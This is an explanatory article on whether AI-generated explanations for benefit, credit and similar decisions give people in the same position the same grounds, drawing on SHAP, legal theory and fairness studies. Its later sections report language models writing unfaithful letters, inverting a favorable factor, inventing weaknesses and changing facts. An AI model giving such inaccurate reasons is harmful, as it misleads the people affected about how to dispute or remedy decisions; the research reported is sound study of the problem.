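# Giving people the same reasons for the same decision: consistency of AI explanations in benefits, credit and content moderation

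## What is a reason in an automated decision, and when are two reasons the same?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to help an official make it. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) lists recruitment, healthcare triage, content moderation and predictive policing among its uses. Welfare agencies and lenders also use it. People usually want to know why a decision went against them, and in many cases European or United States law requires the organization to tell them. Traditionally, the explanation came from a caseworker or a fixed template. A language model can now write a new explanation for each person, so two people with the same case may get different reasons.

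### Decision, ground and wording

"Reason" is used loosely for what a decision notice tells a person, so it helps to separate three parts. The *decision* is the outcome, such as a benefit refused or a post removed. The *ground* is the rule and the fact that the outcome is based on or, where software computes a score instead of applying rules, the factors that moved the score. The *wording* is the text that states the ground to the person, including its length, tone, language and reading level.

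Take two applicants for food assistance, Ana and Ben. Each lives alone and earns $2,000 a month, and the income limit for one person is $1,700 (all these figures are invented). The agency should refuse both. Their letters can still come apart:

| | Ana's letter | Ben's letter | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "Your monthly income of $2,000 is above the $1,700 limit for one person." | "Thank you for applying. Because you earn $2,000 a month and a household of one may earn at most $1,700, we cannot approve your application." | Wording |
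| (b) | As above | "You did not send proof of your rent." | Ground |
| (c) | As above | "We have approved your application." | Decision |

In case (a), both people can check the same figure against a payslip. Case (b) is more serious because Ben will send in his rental contract, wait, and probably be refused again, this time over income. Case (c) is a different sort of problem, which an auditor who reads only refusal letters will never find because Ben's letter is not among them.

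Two reasons are the same when they name the same rule and the same fact, even if the wording differs. Suppose Ben's letter also cites the income limit, but the agency reached $2,000 by adding $1,600 of wages to a $400 gift that he never received. The rule is the same as Ana's but the fact is different, so the ground is different, and Ben has something to dispute that Ana does not. Now suppose his letter says, "You do not meet the program's requirements." That could describe any ground, so the letter fails to give one. This is a worse fault than clumsy wording. A difference in grounds does not prove that either letter is false. If Ana and Ben both earn too much and both forgot the proof of rent, each letter in case (b) is true.

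To make grounds comparable, organizations use *reason codes*, entries from a fixed list that staff or software attach to each decision. CGS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, a Medicare contractor's page for healthcare providers, links one such code to claims denied because the records never arrived. Two letters with the same code rest on the same rule even if they share no sentence. But the code alone seldom includes the fact, so anyone who compared only codes would miss Ben's nonexistent $400.

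### What a language model adds

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a *prompt* containing the instructions and case material, it produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software draws one of them, a process called *sampling*. When a setting called *temperature* is near zero, the software nearly always draws the most likely word. Raising it makes less likely words come up more often. A *session* is a single exchange with its own prompt, history and settings. Ana's and Ben's letters would normally come from separate sessions, with nothing carried over unless an engineer has linked the sessions.

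How much damage this can do depends on the model's role in the decision process. Three arrangements are common, and the reason can change at a different step in each.

### A rule engine decides and a language model explains

A rule engine is software that applies rules written by people to data in fixed fields. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees food assistance, does not even count a tool as AI if it only executes human-defined rules. For Ana the steps would be:

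1. A worker or an online form enters her wages and household size.
2. The engine compares her income with the limit and records a refusal with a reason code.
3. Other software puts the code, the income figure and the limit into a prompt.
4. The language model writes the letter.

The same data always produce the same decision and the same code, so Ana's and Ben's cases can diverge only before or after step 2. Before it, someone can mistype a payslip. After it, the model will vary the wording, which is harmless enough, but it can also omit the $2,000 or add a ground that the engine never used. When an applicant fails several rules, the reasons given may also differ from letter to letter if the engine passes on all the codes and the prompt does not specify which to mention. But the true ground is on file, so anyone with access can check the letter against it.

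### A scoring model decides, and a language model narrates the main factors

Lenders often use a scoring model, fitted to past loans, to estimate an applicant's risk of non-payment from many *features*, meaning recorded characteristics such as the length of the loan or the balance of the applicant's account. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Since the applicant has not failed any single rule, someone then has to work out the reason for a refusal from the score.

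Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual pipeline and built one on several datasets, including 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s. For one applicant it ran like this:

1. The scoring model put the risk at 70%, against a threshold of 25%, so the decision was a refusal.
2. An attribution method called SHAP computed how far each feature had pushed the risk up or down. The software kept the three features with the largest effects.
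3. The software assembled a prompt with a description of the data, a note on what SHAP values mean, the applicant's profile beside the averages for accepted applicants, the three features with their SHAP values, and instructions on content and style.
4. A language model wrote the explanation. It put the 48-month loan first (accepted applicants averaged around 18 months) and the low account balance second, and it described the applicant's credit history as a point in their favor.

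SHAP needs some unpacking, because the ground in this arrangement is whatever SHAP puts on top. The method adapts the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result among the people who produced it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's average estimate across applicants is 30% and its estimate for this applicant is 70%. SHAP divides the 40 points in between among the features. To find the share that belongs to loan length, reveal the applicant's three features to the model in every possible order, and note how far the risk moves when loan length comes in. Three features can come in six orders:

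- first (two orders): the risk rises from 30% to 54%, or 24 points;
- after the account balance alone (one order): from 48% to 80%, or 32 points;
- after the credit history alone (one order): from 24% to 48%, or 24 points;
- last (two orders): from 38% to 70%, or 32 points.

The SHAP value of loan length is the average over the six orders, 28 points. The same procedure, with suitable numbers, gives +20 for the account balance and −8 for the credit history. The three values add up to 40, as required.

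The scoring model needs a value in every field, so to hide a feature, SHAP fills its field with values borrowed from other applicants and averages the results. According to Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, an exact calculation for *d* features takes 2^(*d*−1) combinations for each feature. With the 16 features in their version of the German loan data, that is 32,768 combinations per feature. The estimators they studied therefore rely on samples, and a different sample can produce a different ranking.

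In their example, a credit model refuses a loan to a woman called Alice, and SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three factors. When someone reruns the pipeline with the same trained model and application, the top three are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The model still refuses the loan, but the two lists have no factors in common. Alice might ask for a smaller loan after reading the first list and start saving after reading the second.

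Two explanations that list scored factors can be partly the same. One measure Hwang and colleagues use is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of all listed factors that appear on both lists. Two lists of three that share two factors contain four different factors between them, so their distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Alice's two lists share no factors, so their distance is 1, the maximum. The measure ignores order, which is a weakness if people act on whichever factor comes first, so the researchers also compare rankings.

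Some scoring models avoid this problem. Van den Bulck and colleagues used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, which does not need to sample the combinations. Douglas points out that if the model is a single small decision tree, a lender can find the ground for the decision by tracing the path from income and employment history to the outcome. For more complex models, methods like SHAP only approximate what the model did.

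The language model that writes the final letter can change the ground again. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the decision, and Van den Bulck and colleagues score it on value, sign and rank. For their applicant with the 48-month loan, a letter would fail on value if it gave the length as 36 months, on sign if it counted the credit history against the applicant, and on rank if it placed the account balance above the loan length. The team set the temperature to zero to keep variation between repeated calls small, but this doesn't remove differences already present in the SHAP lists in the prompts, so a letter can be perfectly faithful to either of Alice's lists.

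The way an explanation is generated does not affect the decision, because the model calculates the score first. Retraining the scoring model can change both the decision and its ground, since two models of similar accuracy may rely on different features.

### A language model decides and explains

An organization can also skip the separate engine and put the rules and the case file into one prompt that asks a model for an outcome and a reason. The model generates both as text, and the software extracts the outcome and sends the reason to the person.

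The decision, the ground and the wording can now all change from one session to the next. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which case (c) could happen to Ana and Ben with identical data and an unchanged system. There is also less to check the letter against. A designer can ask the model for a reason code, which makes letters easier to compare, but the model generates the code in the same way as the rest of its answer. An explanation generated after the verdict may only be a plausible case for it. An explanation generated first can influence the verdict, but the order doesn't show that it did. Douglas places large language models among the systems whose path from input to output is too complex to trace.

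### Where such systems are in use

Much of the current activity is in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-assistance scheme. Under a new federal law, most states with too many payment errors must cover part of the cost of benefits. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* puts the threshold at a 6% error rate; the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. States are responding by spending millions of dollars on untested AI that scans applications for mistakes, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

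Most of these tools flag cases and leave the decision to staff. Michigan's tool combines AI with rule-based indicators and ran 17,500 reviews in three months, all before staff approved the case. A Michigan spokesperson said in Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that eligibility staff are responsible for all case decisions. Nevada's tool assigns each potential error a risk score so that workers can start with the worst. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Stratman reported in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits* that New York City's tool looks for mismatches in the calculations before a worker processes the case.

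A flag can still change the ground for a decision. If the software flags Ben but not Ana, a worker may ask only Ben for more documents, and only Ben can then lose his benefit for failing to send them.

Some simpler tools act on their own. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes a rule-based bot in Texas that matches cases against death records. When a person who lives alone is reported dead, the bot updates the case to trigger a notice of adverse action. In Illinois, a bot processes periodic reports from households that declare no change. States may run such bots after notifying the agency, but they need its approval before using AI.

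Little is known about whether a language model writes any of the notices. Michigan has disclosed that its tool runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, but this does not show whether a model writes the notices. In a July letter to the state with a public-records request, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, and requested the text of any notice that tells applicants about the AI.

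Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR in Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, has had private companies use AI to help review requests for certain procedures in six states. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets "auto-approvals" as the aim wherever possible but requires a human clinician to review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires refusal letters to contain a "detailed explanation for the decision". The rules for those letters specify the contents but not whether a person or a language model drafts the explanation.

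The program has gone less smoothly in practice. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) explain in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the program and published more than 800 further pages in October. Among them, Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, found a letter in which CMS confronted the Washington State contractor over blank or incomplete decision letters. A blank letter is the extreme case because it gives neither a ground for the decision nor any wording.

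Software has been used for longer in credit scoring and content moderation, where it often makes the decision itself, by refusing an applicant above a risk threshold or taking down a post. It is much less clear how often a language model writes the resulting notice. Van den Bulck and colleagues studied explanations they had generated themselves from public datasets on borrowers, employees and students, so their work doesn't show what lenders actually send.

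## Should people in the same position get the same reasons?

If Ana and Ben both earn too much and both forgot their proof of rent, the agency can write to Ana about her income and to Ben about the missing proof, and both letters will be true. Both refusals are also correct, so it isn't obvious that the agency has wronged either of them, and the claim that they should get the same reasons needs an argument.

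### A reason covers more than one case

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that giving a reason commits a person to following it in later cases, unless those cases differ in some way that matters. This is because a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because of high cholesterol has a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, although something else about them may outweigh it. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people reasonably rely on it, and it is wrong to invite that reliance and then undercut it.

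Courts sometimes go back on such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing property agreements that excluded buyers by race. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes state action once a court enforces it. That reason would also cover a racially restrictive will, or a trespass claim by an owner who wants someone out because of race, but the Court did not extend it to those cases. Schauer gives this as an example of what lawyers mean by an unprincipled decision.

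Ana's letter, then, commits the agency to refusing anyone who lives alone on more than $1,700 a month. The agency must hold Ben to the same income limit, and refusing him is consistent with that. But nothing so far obliges the agency to tell him about the limit.

People in the same position should get the same reasons because they need to compare cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, explains that people want like cases to come out alike because this is fair to the parties, lets them predict results and settle disputes, and keeps a person's fate from depending on which official gets the file. Nobody can check whether an agency meets this standard if its letters cite whichever ground came up first. If the agency later approved someone with Ana's income, she would have a complaint. Ben would have the same complaint but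 wouldn't know it, because he thinks his problem was the rent.

Advocates also need reasons they can compare across cases. CGRS (2025), a refugee-law center in San Francisco, describes research by Karen Musalo and co-authors on why immigration judges refuse asylum, which grant rates alone can't show. Many refusals came from overly narrow readings of the law, which a lawyer can prepare for, and disbelief of the applicant was not the most common reason.

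The stated ground also matters in court. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records need to preserve, explains that US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not supply new ones. So if the rent is the only ground on record and Ben can show that he did send the contract, the agency can't defend its decision in court by citing his income instead.

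### When the same letter is the wrong letter

People in the same position can get the same reasons in different letters. A blind applicant may need a file that works with a screen reader, and someone who reads only Vietnamese needs a letter in Vietnamese. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, lists consistent application among the signs by which people recognize that power is not arbitrary, and also argues for plain-language letters and for reasons in forms that the local audience finds credible. These demands are compatible because an institution can apply the same rule to everyone while adapting its explanation to the reader.

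Explanations of individual facts need to be specific to each person. *Record Sufficiency* gives the example of Australia, where an official required by statute to give written reasons must state their findings on the important facts and identify the evidence for them. A letter that did this for Ana would cite her payslip. Sending Ben the same text would be an error even if the whole rule applied to him too.

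An institution can also be consistent by explaining nothing. Schauer notes that in its 2006 term the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions. When the Court turns a petition down, it typically gives no explanation, so petitioners all get the same treatment but learn nothing from it. The Court could not explain thousands of refusals a year, but Schauer's argument also suggests a less innocent motive for vagueness. If every reason restricts what the giver may do next, an institution that wants to keep its options open will give narrow reasons, or none. An agency under pressure to be consistent could respond by saying only "You do not meet the program's requirements", and platforms face the same temptation when they remove posts.

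The last objection concerns the decision as well as the letter. When a statute gives an official discretion, English law does not let the official apply a policy so rigidly that no exception is possible, which lawyers call fettering discretion. In the leading case, *British Oxygen*, the House of Lords allowed a ministry to keep a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25, provided that it would still listen to an applicant with something new to say. Schauer's account can accommodate this rule because the commitment he describes is only presumptive. The official may depart from an earlier reason but must be able to name the fact that makes the new case different.

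### Arbitrary decisions at scale

The argument so far depends on the assumption that people are entitled to consistency. Creel and Hellman (2022) deny this in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* for fields such as hiring and lending, where no specific criteria bind the decision-maker.

Creel and Hellman begin by asking what a rejected borrower could mean by calling a decision arbitrary. An algorithm is a set of rules, so the borrower can't easily mean that the lender followed none. They argue that the borrower most plausibly means that the lender used a tool badly suited to the lender's own aims, such as one that turns away people who would have repaid. This complaint is odd because it implies that the lender had a duty to the borrower to pursue its own profit more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty.

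They don't think the principle of treating like cases alike shows that an arbitrary refusal wrongs the person refused. Following the legal theorist Peter Westen, they argue that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A lender that accepts one of two equally safe borrowers and refuses the other has again only served its own purpose badly. They conclude that an isolated arbitrary refusal wrongs nobody unless some other right is involved, as in criminal justice, or perhaps when an employer announces its criteria, lets applicants rely on them and then uses different ones.

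Their verdict changes when many lenders use the same tool, or different tools trained on the same data, because someone whom one lender wrongly refuses is then likely to be refused by the rest. Shutting a person out of credit or work altogether needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. The usual statistical checks for fairness between groups can miss this exclusion, because error rates can be equal across groups even when the same individuals are repeatedly misjudged.

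Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness as a remedy. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them well qualified, and two equally accurate models, each of which misses a different one of the ten. If every employer uses the first model, the person it misses gets no interviews. If software picks one of the two models at random for each decision, both of the people who might be missed have a chance of an interview somewhere.

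*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) extends the argument by treating shared models as bottlenecks that can block the same people from many opportunities at once. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) extends it to anti-discrimination law.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the main reply. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and both use the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first rejected. One candidate is left without a job, as would also happen if the firms ranked people differently. As long as the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm can change who misses out but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan think lending works roughly the same way, because lenders have a limited amount of money to lend.

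Hedden and Raghavan accept that the reply fails where nothing limits the supply. For example, every film award jury could give its prize to the same actor. They take an objection about accuracy more seriously. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that firms can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even one that is more accurate for each firm on its own, because independent judgments bring in more information. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the loss, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always feasible.

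Food assistance is closer to the film awards than to the jobs. A state doesn't have a fixed number of places to fill, so if several states bought the same faulty tool, each wrongful refusal would add to the total number of refusals. The first half of Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't apply to Ana and Ben because the program has published criteria. Ben can claim that the agency should apply its own income limit to him correctly without relying on a general right against arbitrariness.

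The dispute is still open for lenders. If a lender uses the random remedy, choosing between two models by chance, two identical applicants may get different reasons by design, each accurate for the model that produced it. An honest notice would have to mention the random choice, because otherwise each applicant would assume the factors listed were the lender's settled view of them.

### A test for two letters

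Creel and Hellman still see three uses for explanations, even where nobody has a right to a sensible decision. An explanation can help to keep prohibited factors such as race out of the decision, it can point applicants to things they could improve, and it can let them correct false data. Their example of the last is a woman whom a lender refuses over a bankruptcy that never happened. All three depend on the ground, and they suggest a test for comparing two people's letters:

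*The grounds should match when the relevant facts match. The wording may vary as long as each person can learn the same things from it and do the same things with it.*

"Relevant" means relevant under the rule, so Ana's and Ben's household sizes matter but their first names don't. Three harder cases, with invented details, show how the test works.

In the case of the simplified letter, Ana gets two pages that give both grounds, her income and the missing proof of rent. Ben has a learning disability and gets an easy-read version that mentions only his income, because its designer wanted one message per letter. Everything in it is true. A month later both lose some hours at work and their incomes drop to $1,500. Ana applies again with her rental contract and gets the benefit. Ben applies again without his, and the agency refuses him. His letter fails the test because he could not do what Ana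 did. One more sentence would have fixed it: "If you apply again, send proof of your rent." Leaving out the second ground would be harmless only if it could no longer affect him, for instance because the agency had since received his contract. An explanation of a scored loan decision has to leave out some factors, since nearly every feature moves the score a little. The lender should then use the same cut-off for including factors in the long and short versions.

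In the second case, the English letter compares the applicant's "monthly income before tax" of $2,000 with the limit. The translation leaves out "before tax". Its reader takes home $1,650, sees a limit of $1,700, and concludes that the agency has made a mistake. She spends weeks on a hopeless appeal. The rule and the figure are the same in both letters and the translation reads well, but only the English reader learns that the limit applies to income before tax.

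In the third case, by contrast, the letters are identical but should differ. Two people miss a deadline for reporting their earnings, and the agency may excuse anyone with good cause. One forgot, and the other was in the hospital and wrote to say so. Both get the same explanation: "You did not report your earnings by June 30." That is enough for the person who forgot. But the hospital patient can't tell whether the agency never read her note or found her excuse too weak, so she doesn't know whether to send it again or find better evidence. Her letter should include a finding on her hospital stay, because it is a relevant difference between the two cases.

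The test compares letters only with each other, so two letters that give the same false ground would pass. It also assumes that someone can identify the ground. This is easy when a rule engine has recorded a code, but much harder when rerunning the same credit decision can produce a different list of factors, as Hwang and colleagues found.

### How consistent are human officials?

Human officials would often fail to reach the same decision for people in the same position, which is a much easier test than giving them the same reasons. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues analyzed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68% depending on the officer. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another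 in the same building.

When a court assigns cases at random, the second judge is unlikely to have had stronger cases overall. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a nonprofit that analyzes government data, explains that with enough cases, random assignment gives each judge an equivalent mix, much as it gives each treatment in a drug trial an equivalent mix of patients. TRAC warns that this reasoning doesn't apply to judges in different courts, because one of them may see fewer valid claims.

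The gaps have not closed since. After the government introduced more training, mentoring and supervision, the disparities shrank somewhat by 2009 but had risen markedly by 2016, according to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that, for the six years to August 2025, judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures are cruder than the Miami comparison because they combine all nationalities and because some judges hear more cases of people in detention.

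Decisions also vary by judge outside asylum. Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, described the asylum findings as "deja vu" for anyone who knew other agencies. In disability benefits, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2017 that the approval rate for a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

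These numbers all concern decisions, and there is much less evidence on whether officials who reach the same decision do so for the same reasons. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) tests this indirectly, by fitting simple models to one judge's decisions and trying them on other judges' cases. In one comparison, a set of models explained one judge's decisions almost equally well, but all of them failed to explain those of two colleagues. This suggests that the judges weighed the facts differently, although a model that predicts a judge's decisions need not match the reasons the judge would give.

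Being more consistent than this is not enough for an AI system, because the bar is very low and a system could clear it by being uniformly harsh. TRAC's *Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, an older set of figures, shows Atlanta's four judges denying between 79.2% and 82.5% of claims, while New York's 36 judges ranged from 9.5% to 91.6%. Atlanta was far more consistent, but that doesn't make its decisions more accurate. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of all asylum cases in June 2026, a rate so high that it leaves them little room to disagree.

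A better standard depends on what the software is doing. If it applies an income limit to figures in fixed fields, as in Ana's case, there is no good excuse for giving two people with the same facts different grounds, even if caseworkers might often have done so. If the decision calls for judgment, as with the hospital patient, some variation is legitimate, but the agency should be able to point to the fact that explains it. It is fair to hold software to a higher standard here than a judge, because an agency can submit the same file to a program a hundred times and compare the results, while a judge can't rehear a case with no memory of the first hearing.

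Software might also help human adjudicators decide more consistently. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes systems, trained on past benefit and immigration decisions, that would alert them to inconsistent results in similar cases. For such a system to catch a case like Ben's, where the result was right and only the ground differed, officials would have to record their grounds in a form it can compare.

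## Do people with the same case get different explanations or decisions?

In experiments, people with the same case often get different explanations or decisions. Some differences reflect a *group disparity*, which consistently favors one group, as when letters to women are less accurate on average than letters to men. Others reflect *individual instability*, which can favor anyone regardless of group, as when only one of two people with the same complaint gets a refund. Researchers look for group disparities by averaging signed differences, so random variation largely cancels out. They look for instability by counting every difference, which adds up random variation, so they also need to know how often results differ when nothing has changed.

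### Explaining the same rejection to different people

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the most detailed test of explanations. They applied the SHAP pipeline described earlier to 400 rejected people, 100 from each of four public datasets. These people were the German loan applicants, employees of Saudi companies, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. The decisions outside credit were hypothetical. For example, the team treated a prediction that an employee would quit as grounds for refusing a promotion.

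The scoring models never used protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health, so the decision and the SHAP list stayed fixed. The researchers varied only what the language model saw. One prompt disclosed the person's true attributes and another withheld them. A third swapped one attribute for a different value and left the rest of the profile alone, so that it might present a woman's loan application as a man's. These prompts allow five comparisons, shown here for sex:

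| Comparison | Letters compared | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Women's and men's, with sex disclosed | Any cause |
| Indirect | Women's and men's, with sex withheld | Other facts in their profiles |
| Disclosure | The same women's, with sex disclosed and withheld | Mentioning sex at all |
| Direct | The same women's, labeled as women and as men | The label |
| Value | Women's labeled as men, and actual men's | Other facts in their profiles, with the label held constant |

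Only the disclosure and direct comparisons keep the case the same. The other three compare different people, who may have asked for different loans or held different jobs.

The team scored each letter's faithfulness and tone and recorded which factors it mentioned. To score tone, they counted words from a standard list of positive and negative terms and computed (positive − negative) / (positive + negative), which runs from −1 to 1. A separate model, Grok 4.20, extracted the claims from the letters. The team checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

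The researchers found 59 statistically significant differences: 19 in faithfulness, 34 in what the letters mentioned and 6 in tone. The total overstates the number of distinct differences because it counts some behaviors several times under different measures. A few of the 59 may also be due to chance, since the team corrected for multiple testing only within small batches. They couldn't identify a cause for six of the faithfulness differences. The findings deserve most weight where the researchers read the letters and worked out what had gone wrong.

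One of these involves work experience in the Saudi data. Having one to five years of experience always lowered the predicted risk of quitting, but GPT-4o-mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that people with longer experience tended to be more committed. Some 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. The letters therefore got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men.

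The label had little effect on this kind of error. The same mistake produced a gap between younger and older employees, but relabeling the younger ones as older barely changed accuracy, from 34% to 32%. So this is a disparity between groups even though people with the same profile get the same treatment. A man and a woman who each have three years' experience would probably get the same false reason, and either might wait years to fix something that already counted in their favor.

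The models made up reasons in some letters. For a third of the students, all three top factors pointed toward passing, so none of them justified the remedial classes. In these cases, both Mistral models sometimes presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". This situation was more common among students in poor health (44% against 25%), so they received more of these false reasons. GPT-4o-mini also changed facts, telling some employees with outside job offers that they had few.

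The more expensive models made far fewer such errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a factor right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4%, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o-mini. None of the 19 faithfulness differences came from Claude or GPT-4.1.

The label had more effect on what the letters mentioned. Swapping the label alone produced 11 of the 59 differences, and 10 of those concerned content or tone. When the researchers changed healthy students' label to bad health, the share of GPT-4o-mini's letters that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. In the original letters, nearly half of the mentions of health claimed that it affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the scoring model hadn't used it. Two students with the same record could therefore get different reasons, one of them false, as in Ben's letter about the rent.

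Claude, by contrast, added a disclaimer to the law-school letters saying that gender and race had played no role. It did this for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones, and relabeling the non-white applicants as white cut their rate to 10%. The disclaimer is true, and some readers may welcome it, but it takes up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants covered 28.0% of the factors outside the top three when the prompt didn't disclose race and 14.7% when it did. Each profile had only three such factors, so the average number covered fell from about 0.8 to 0.4.

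The differences in tone were small. GPT-4.1 wrote less positive letters to boys than to girls (0.37 against 0.44), and relabeling girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. In a letter with 28 words that count as positive or negative, a gap of 0.07 amounts to one negative word in place of a positive one. Nobody tested these letters on readers, so it is unknown whether a reader would notice.

Some differences between groups are harmless because the letters reflect each person's facts. Claude and GPT-4o-mini mentioned undergraduate grades more often in letters to women, mainly because more women had above-average grades. When the researchers relabeled men as women, those men did not get the same mentions.

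The study's main gap is that the team generated each letter only once, with one prompt template, so the study can't show how much a letter would change on a second run. This matters less for the direct comparison, because random variation would add a disclaimer about as often as it removed one. It is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between disclaimer rates of 38% and 10%.

### Changing only the name

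*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) came closer to testing how a model explains a decision when it has no record to draw on. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios, 20 each on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario stated the outcome and asked the model to explain it. The two versions of each scenario differed only in the person's demographic marker, such as a name that suggests a different sex, race or religion. Five models gave 400 pairs of explanations.

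Veldanda compared the two explanations in each pair on eight measures: length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging, reading grade, variety of vocabulary, density of technical terms, and how much the text changed when the model had to justify the opposite outcome. None of these measures whether a reason is true, because the scenarios don't record the grounds for the decision.

On average, the paired explanations differed by 30 words in length (median 13.5) and by two school grades in reading level. All eight measures were statistically significant, with p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) below 10⁻⁶². The test was almost certain to produce a significant result, so these p-values are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

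The problem is that Veldanda used absolute differences, so an explanation 20 words longer than the other and one 20 words shorter both count as a difference of 20. Veldanda then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the typical difference was above zero. Because absolute differences can't be negative, the result will be above zero unless nearly all the pairs are identical, even if both explanations in each pair were written for the same person. The test ranks the differences by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones. With no negative ones, the result depends almost entirely on the number of pairs. Any 400 pairs that differ at all, whether by one word or a hundred, give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, close to Veldanda's smallest, 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷.

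The reported effect sizes have a similar flaw. Veldanda divided the mean absolute difference by its standard deviation and got values between 0.46 and 0.86, the highest of which count as "large" by the usual convention. The same calculation would give about 1.3 if names had no effect and the differences were normally distributed noise around zero.

A baseline could have supported Veldanda's main result. Veldanda would have needed to run the same scenario twice with the same name, and ideally with two names from the same group, then show that differences between groups were larger than the differences between these runs. The paper reports no such runs. They are needed even at temperature zero, the setting Veldanda used, because *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) found that commercial deployments did not always reproduce their assessments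 for identical requests at that setting.

The signed differences are more useful because noise cancels out in them. Asterisks mark the ones that reached the 5% significance level:

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | −0.46 |
| Racial minority minus White | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | −0.14 |
| Older minus younger | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
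| Muslim minus Christian | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.58* |
| Several attributes combined | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.26 |

Tone and technical vocabulary barely differed for any group. Of the 25 signed comparisons, 4 reached significance, while chance alone would produce about one. Women received longer explanations than men, and the difference in length by race was about two words. These results don't match the invented example that opens Veldanda's paper, in which a White man gets a detailed rejection and a Black woman gets one curt sentence.

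The result for Muslim names is the most worrying, because people who are given fewer reasons have less to contest. But the 40 pairs come from only eight scenarios, each run on five models, so the result needs a larger replication.

Models differed far more than groups did. Paired explanations from Qwen3 32B differed by 74 words on average, and those from Llama 3.3 70B by 12.6. Qwen3 sometimes produced fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. The names may not have caused this, because Veldanda capped each output at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and deleted Qwen3's scratchpad reasoning before measuring. A long scratchpad could have left little room for the explanation.

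Names also vary in how well they signal a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to guess a user's race from prompts with various cues and found that some cues led to the intended guess far more often than others. A study that finds no effect of names may have used names that the model didn't associate with the group.

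### Names and decisions

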